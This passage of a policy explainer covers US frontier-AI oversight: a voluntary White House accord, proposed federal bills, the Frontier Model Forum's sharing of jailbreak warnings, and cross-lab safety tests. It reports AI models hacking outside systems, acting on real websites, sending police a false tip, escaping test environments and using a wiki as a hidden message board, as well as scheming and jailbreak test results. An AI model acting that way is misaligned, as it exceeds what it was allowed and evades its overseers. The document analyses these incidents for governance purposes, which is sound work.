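The internal layers also address the problem of executives ignoring staff warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models hacked outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the safety team might have heard those warnings. However, the committee's independence would depend on the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

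The four layers closely resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The company pays the outside auditor there too. But accountants work to detailed common standards, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a separate body to inspect the audit firms. The accord has no equivalent of either, so its auditors are in a position closer to that of the credit rating agencies than to FINRA's. (Some bills in Congress would put private verification bodies on a legal footing.)

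Suppose the developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws has signed the accord. Its controls should detect the hacking ability, and the auditor should confirm that the controls work. The developer could still release the model, because the accord sets no level of danger at which it must stop. The accord also doesn't require it to tell the government or its rival what it found. If the rival has not signed, it has made no promise. The accord does not change what either developer gains or loses by releasing early, except through the embarrassment of a bad audit that becomes public.

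### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to follow up the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, identified Clayton and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as its heads. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Ferguson is one of three vice-chairs. The others are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who used to work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

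The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force would commission the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses with both civilian and military value, and "model control and accountability". Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first official meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

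Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The need for one had become obvious a few days earlier. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Anthropic's 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July another Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

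*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any such "rogue" behaviour and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they issued no new rule with the warning. A developer in Europe that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. US officials have told developers to act quickly but have not publicly defined an incident or named a penalty. After the export-control letter in June, though, few companies would assume that Washington could not punish them.

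The reporting system could be very useful even without fines, because an escape at one developer may reveal a weakness that others share. But if the reports go only to defence and intelligence officials, rivals and the public may learn nothing from them. A duty to report also doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident, which was part of the problem in Philadelphia.

### Deadlines for December and January

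The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the Force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
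| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and, if it can, convene independent board members to check compliance |

These dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

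The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire their auditors a month before they need the standards that the auditors will check. Those standards are internal, so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's. The commitments don't specify what makes an auditor independent, whether the auditor can examine unreleased models, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. The promise about the board is weaker still, because a company only has to aim to hold the meeting.

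### The promises of 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before, in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees the voluntary framework in Trump's June order as a continuation of that approach, with more emphasis on national security.

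Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord also signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth, xAI, was founded that year. The new accord calls for more oversight within each company, especially an external audit of its controls and a board committee, and it includes dates. But it drops the 2023 promise of public reports on models' capabilities and limits, which outsiders could check.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight promises, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

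A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only public evidence and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study also can't show how much of the good behaviour the promises caused, since some companies would probably have tested their models anyway. Still, it shows that two years after the first promises, outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept them. Anyone who repeats the study for the 2026 accord will be able to check which companies hired an auditor by 31 December, but will learn little about their models unless the companies publish what the auditors find.

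## Bills in Congress for a federal AI regulator

The six companies that signed the White House accord accepted that Congress might one day turn their promises into law, and members of Congress are already trying to write such a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI at the start of December. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block a dangerous model. None has passed either chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

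### How the June draft lost its override of state law

In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In the U.S. Senate, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Another bill, by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither bill became law.

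The current round began in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It would also have preempted, or overridden, for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought preemption made it worse than nothing.

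Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They narrowed the preemption to new state duties on transparency, auditing, verification and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it would still have affected laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block models and, again, preempt state laws.

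Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, sets a federal minimum instead. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. A single national rule was probably the main attraction of the original deal for many companies and Republicans, so dropping it may lose votes. But a federal minimum would leave room for California to set its own rules. A report commissioned by the state's governor has proposed emergency shutdown orders and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successor. The governor-elect plans to work on the proposals with the legislature from January, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

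### What each bill would require

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator in the Commerce Department | New under secretary for AI security | New regulator | CAISI, with blocking power for the commerce secretary |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
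| Condition for release | No approval or binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The FRONTIER Act's July text is the most detailed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, South Korea's threshold, and adds duties as companies get bigger:

- Every developer of such a model publishes a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release, and tells the under secretary about critical safety incidents.
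- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, follows it, and pays for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must keep a private verifier to assess its safety work continuously.

These figures come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Dangerous models could therefore escape the law if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. The bill defines incidents more broadly than the EU's AI Act does. It includes any loss of control, whether or not it does damage, so the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 would probably have qualified.

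The under secretary would set the minimum that safety frameworks must contain, but each developer would choose its own danger thresholds. Breaking the rules could cost $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a single violation would cost it less than 2% of its revenue.

Violating an emergency order would carry higher penalties, up to $10 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require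 a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in court.

Officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on those grounds. In June 2026, they could not have used export controls merely because they feared an imminent catastrophe, though they might still have cited the danger of foreign military use.

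Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the administration's current practice into law. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

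The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. Developers would be liable even when tests missed the danger, but a developer couldn't fully pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

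### Private verifiers or government evaluators

An independent verification organisation is a private body, recognised by government, that checks whether a developer meets safety requirements. Under the July FRONTIER text, an organisation seeking a licence would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests, its methods for keeping them current and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Once licensed, the verifier could access a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

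A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a good reason to document problems. But a developer could still look for a lenient verifier among those with licences. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would have broad immunity except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct (PolicyRisk's *HR9925*).

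Verifiers would also apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the damage from a disaster at $1 trillion, the model passes at a 1% chance of disaster (an expected loss of $10 billion) but fails at 10% (an expected loss of $100 billion). Nobody can yet measure that probability well enough to distinguish the two cases.

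Supporters think private bodies can keep up with the technology better than officials. Trahan's office calls them "inherently more agile" in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real results. But the US has only about five frontier developers. Commenting on an OpenAI plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

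The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. They could see a dangerous ability emerge during development, when it is easier to change course. Developers would also find it harder to hide an awkward result from evaluators who are there every week. But the evaluators might grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, or hope for jobs with them. Rotating staff between companies would help, though some knowledge of a developer's systems would be lost with each move.

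### Limits on growth and an 18-month wait

The November FRONTIER revision adds recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. The SAFE draft goes further and would let CAISI require a developer to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

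Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. An inspector can check how many chips a developer used and for how long, but better algorithms would let capabilities grow even if computing power stayed flat. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but needs tests that developers can't game. Either kind would bind American rivals equally, so a developer that slowed down would not lose ground to another in the same country. (Voluntary slowdowns raise separate problems, including antitrust law.)

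Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it on 1 March 2027. A regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, and the July FRONTIER text also allows 180 days for the main regulations and a year for the first frameworks and audits. Those deadlines look optimistic because, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out, the July bill creates its regulator in just one line of the definitions.

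The commerce secretary would get SAFE's emergency powers almost immediately. But until evaluators are inside the companies, the secretary would depend on voluntary tests and tips from competitors, much as in the Fable case. Congress could shorten this period by starting evaluators' access and incident reporting early and leaving the standards until later.

### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its danger threshold uses the same casualty and damage figures as FRONTIER's, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

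The important differences between Anthropic's version and FRONTIER are procedural. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. Under FRONTIER, the secretary acts first and the developer can challenge the order afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's version might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost its two best models to an export-control letter four months earlier. The letter gave no public evidence, so that reason is not purely selfish. But a fast hearing after a short emergency order would also protect developers, without leaving a dangerous model on sale during the court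 case.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would have overridden some state laws. The company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Lessons from drugs, aircraft and reactors

MONITOR's approval requirement has many precedents, including the FDA's approval of new drugs. A drug company needs the agency's permission even to begin testing a new drug on people. It then runs trials on progressively larger groups, and the agency usually takes about a year to review the results. The company pays for the trials and has to prove that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

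That burden of proof could carry over to AI, and it may matter more than any other feature. When the science is uncertain, the side that has to prove its case often loses. Under MONITOR that would presumably be the developer, while under a FRONTIER emergency order it would be the government. Staged trials also have an AI equivalent, because a developer can give a model to a few vetted customers before releasing it to the public. But the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and a general-purpose model has no such use.

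Aircraft approval shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's own employees to check its product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design before an airline can fly it, but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Late in development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power, and key FAA officials did not know. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. AI developers also update products in steps that each look small. FRONTIER would require a new report after a "substantial modification", so the under secretary's definition of that term would determine which updates need one.

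A nuclear company needs a licence before it builds a reactor. The equivalent for AI would be approval before training, which none of the three bills clearly requires, though SAFE's limits on inputs come close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at operating plants and moves them after some years to keep them independent. These inspectors are the nearest model for SAFE's embedded evaluators. The commission's timetable would suit AI poorly, however. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 for licences to build and run two reactors and got them in February 2012, a period that would span several generations of AI models.

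All three industries also have better measurements than AI does. Engineers know roughly how metal fatigues and reactors overheat, and drug researchers can compare deaths in two similar groups. An AI licence would have to rest on weaker evidence, so it should probably expire quickly. Expiry would do little to control open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release, so the decision before release matters much more for them.

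### Could a licence survive in court?

A developer could argue that software and its output are speech, and that a licence is a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. But courts also treat software as a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a licence based on hacking or weapons tests in the same way, but almost certainly not one that judged political answers, as China's standard does.

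In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court also set procedural conditions for film licensing. Officials had to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. FRONTIER's emergency orders come close to meeting these conditions. MONITOR's advance approval would be easier to challenge if a court decided that releasing a model was speech. Compulsory safety reports also carry some legal risk, since an appeals court found in 2024 that California probably could not force social media companies to explain how they moderate controversial content. Test results on cyberattacks are more factual than those explanations and look more like ordinary product disclosures.

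A second group of objections concerns how much power Congress can give an agency. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Both rulings strengthen the case for a detailed statute and make it risky to stretch old laws to cover AI. SAFE's growth limits are less vulnerable to a challenge under *West Virginia* because the draft states the power explicitly. Opponents could still argue that Congress had given CAISI too little guidance on how to use it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint about a telecoms fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and allowed a private body to help because the agency kept the final say. FRONTIER's verifiers fit that pattern, since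 only the secretary can issue an order.

The third objection concerns the president's power to remove the regulator's head. Congress might want someone the president can't dismiss for an unwelcome decision, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protection. In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that the president must be able to remove the single director of the consumer finance agency. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department avoids this dispute, because the president can already dismiss the commerce secretary.

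It also leaves the political problem unsolved, because the same secretary who cut off Anthropic's models in June would hold the new powers. Under the July text, the secretary would also appoint the under secretary, rather than the president with the Senate's consent. A separate department would not fix this, because presidents can dismiss Cabinet members too. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a department in September, in a bill that would also ban superintelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Written findings, deadlines and court review are more realistic protections. Whistleblower protections would also help, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

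### Cost, delay and the advantage of size

Industry groups objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Audits are cheap for a company that spends billions on development, so delay is the more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows. If the agency has too few staff, it must either delay safe models or allow the release of dangerous ones.

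Staffing model reviews may be feasible. If five developers each released six important models a year, and five examiners spent four weeks on each model, the reviews would take 600 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time staff. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, but they have other work, and stationing evaluators permanently in every company would require many more people.

The sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill answer the worry that regulation favours large developers by saying that its spending thresholds spare smaller innovators (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The thresholds address competition well but leave a gap in safety, because a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply. A better compromise would be to exempt small companies from paperwork but test any model with a dangerous ability. MONITOR carries the greatest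 risk of entrenching incumbents, since a start-up waiting for its first approval has no older model to sell.

### The hacking model under the three bills

Suppose Congress has passed one of the bills and its duties are in force. The Californian developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws is large enough to be subject to all of them, and it wants to launch the model in a month.

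Under FRONTIER, the developer's verifier can already see the model's test results. If the verifier judges that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary is notified within 72 hours and can suspend the launch. The developer will argue that its safeguards make an attack causing a billion dollars in damage unlikely. If the verifier accepts that argument, the developer publishes its report and releases the model without needing anyone's approval.

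Under MONITOR, the developer can't launch until the government approves, even if the month passes without a decision. Officials might first approve a version for vetted security firms. The rival a few weeks behind also needs approval, so neither company can get ahead by skipping the tests, but whichever is approved first wins customers.

SAFE's evaluators would probably have noticed the hacking ability before the developer's staff began using the model widely. They would test the model against federal standards, and the secretary could block it. If the model later attacked a bank on its own, the developer would be liable. If a criminal told it to attack the bank, the liability rule for unintended actions might not apply, because the user intended the attack.

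If the developer launches in the first year after SAFE becomes law, however, only an emergency order could stop the release, because SAFE's evaluators and standards would not yet be in place.

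## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing safety information between competitors

The bills in Congress mostly concern what developers must tell the government. Developers also have reasons to warn each other, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on a rival's model too. Since March 2025, six American companies have had an agreement for sharing such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit.

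### Six members and the conditions for joining

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and others (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. Member fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). FINRA, by contrast, must give public members a majority on its board. The founders had also planned an advisory board of people with a range of backgrounds, but *Our mission* doesn't mention one.

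To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company needs a model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat behind the leaders can still qualify. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum has no legal power over its members.

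The Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying and has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Industry influence was a concern from the start, and one expert quoted by Confino (2023) thought it was up to policymakers to make sure that industry's input did not lead to lax rules.

### What members may share and how they may use it

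The members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out the agreement with the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate a model | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
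| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action |

Only members can receive this information, and they can use it only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests, or training a model to close a known safety gap. They can't use it to win customers from the company that sent it. This limit may be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have learned about a rival's model.

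The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential and protect intellectual property. It does not appear to have published the agreement. Its *Privacy Notice* shows that the exchange can involve personal data, which might include details of a suspected attacker's account.

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest category of information to share. A developer that tells a rival its unreleased model can hack also reveals how advanced the model is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race, this openness would make it easier for both companies to hold back. But a developer that wanted to race could keep quiet, so its silence can't reassure its rivals.

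### How a warning could travel

Suppose the developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws belongs to the Forum. It has put the model on sale with safeguards that refuse requests to write attacks. One of its researchers then finds that disguising a request in a certain way gets past them. The Forum has not described its procedure in detail, but the published rules suggest these steps:

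1. The developer's safety team confirms the problem and decides whether to tell the other members. The agreement is voluntary, so it can decide not to.
2. It sends a description and some test examples to the other five companies through the Forum.
3. Each company tries the method on its own models. Suppose it works at three of them.
4. Those three use the examples to train their models or filters to recognise the method.
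5. The developer publishes the finding, if it wants to, after the others have had time to respond.

If the developer published first, criminals could use the method while three rivals were still unprotected. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. A developer outside the Forum might not learn of a jailbreak until it was published.

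Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for Claude Fable. Amazon and Anthropic are both Forum members, and the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, yet Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether Amazon also used the Forum's channel. If it did, the warning did not settle the matter between the two companies; otherwise, a member did not use the channel in the most important known case.

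### What the Forum has reported

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that members had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that someone could ask for harmless or harmful reasons. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

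Neither account gave the number of warnings, the time companies took to act on them, or an example of a prevented attack. One company might have contributed most of the material. The Forum has a good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but that reason doesn't apply to a yearly count of warnings or the average time to a fix.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, separates them. Applied to the jailbreak, the distinctions look like this:

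| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | Within a set time after an incident | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers and governments exchange information | Usually a company notifies an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Limiting the damage and recovering |
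| Jailbreak example | Warning rivals about the method | Telling an authority that criminals used it against a hospital | Blocking their accounts and fixing the safeguard |

The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the standards agency NIST that it has no part in mandatory reporting. In its brief, the Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem also obliges them to report it to a regulator. This is plausible, and lawmakers could avoid this effect by basing the duty to report on the incident itself, whether or not the company has told anyone else.

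The brief also favours narrow definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis. The Forum's members would have less to report under such rules, so this advice deserves more caution. The EU's Code of Practice already gives companies time to find the cause. After the first report, a signatory sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

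Near misses are a more serious disagreement. The Forum thinks voluntary channels usually suit them better than formal reports. But Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the incident became public in September. Whether it told the other members is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report even harmless losses of control. (The White House's AI task force is planning its own system for early warnings.)

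### When rivals share and when they hold back

American banks have had an information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, since 1999. Its thousands of members exchange warnings about fraud and cyberattacks, each labelled to show how widely recipients may share it. The case for sharing is similar in AI, because an attacker who succeeds against one company can try the same method on the next.

A company may still prefer to receive warnings without sending any. Suppose the sender of each warning loses 1 unit of value, in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five members gains 2. If all six companies send one warning, each gains 10 units and loses 1, leaving 9. A company that stays silent while the others share keeps all 10. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn described this free-rider problem in computer security in 2003. Sharing can lower everyone's costs, but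 without some incentive each company is tempted to contribute too little.

Trust also affects how much organizations share. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through a federal exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. Sharing has worked better in aviation, where pilots and other staff have sent more than two million confidential safety reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that staff report promptly. NASA also publishes reports with the names removed, so outsiders can learn from them.

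This history supports the Forum's claim that companies share more when they don't fear punishment. The Forum's six companies can notice a member that never contributes more easily than thousands of banks can. But in such a small group, the sender of an anonymous warning is easier to identify, and losing one major contributor would do more damage.

In testimony in June 2026, Meserole asked Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. He argued that the hacking abilities of recent models followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone, but acknowledged that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been fairly low. The Forum had promised in 2023 to share knowledge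 with policymakers, but its public work had apparently not reached enough of them.

### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect when Chinese competitors broke their terms of service by distilling their models.

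Sharing information could help because a company copying several models may spread its questions over many accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic might each see only a few thousand unremarkable requests. If they could see that the same network of accounts was behind both sets of requests, they would recognise the pattern more easily.

Meserole defends this work on safety grounds. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copy's developer publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) also mentions the companies' worry about national security. But City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the companies as defending their commercial advantage against cheaper competitors.

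Both motives are probably real. Someone who distils a hacking model creates a danger, while someone who distils a model that summarises legal contracts mainly takes business from its developer. The agreement is limited to safety and security purposes, which would fit the first case much better than the second. Nobody outside the Forum can check whether its members observe that distinction, and Meserole himself asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation. The public would have more reason to trust the arrangement if the companies showed that they share warnings just as readily about dangers that cost them no sales.

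### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open form of cooperation. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own models:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were generally good at putting a developer's rules ahead of a user's attempts to override them. There were exceptions. In one test, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and explained that it would refuse, but repeated the password in doing so.
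- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.
- **False answers.** The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
- **Scheming.** In tests of whether a model would deceive people or secretly pursue its own aims, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Reasoning at length before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with it.

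Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), but some were too willing to help with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often than o3, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The comparisons are rough. People had developed the prompts for one test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the prompts may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions for reasons like this. The tested models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release.

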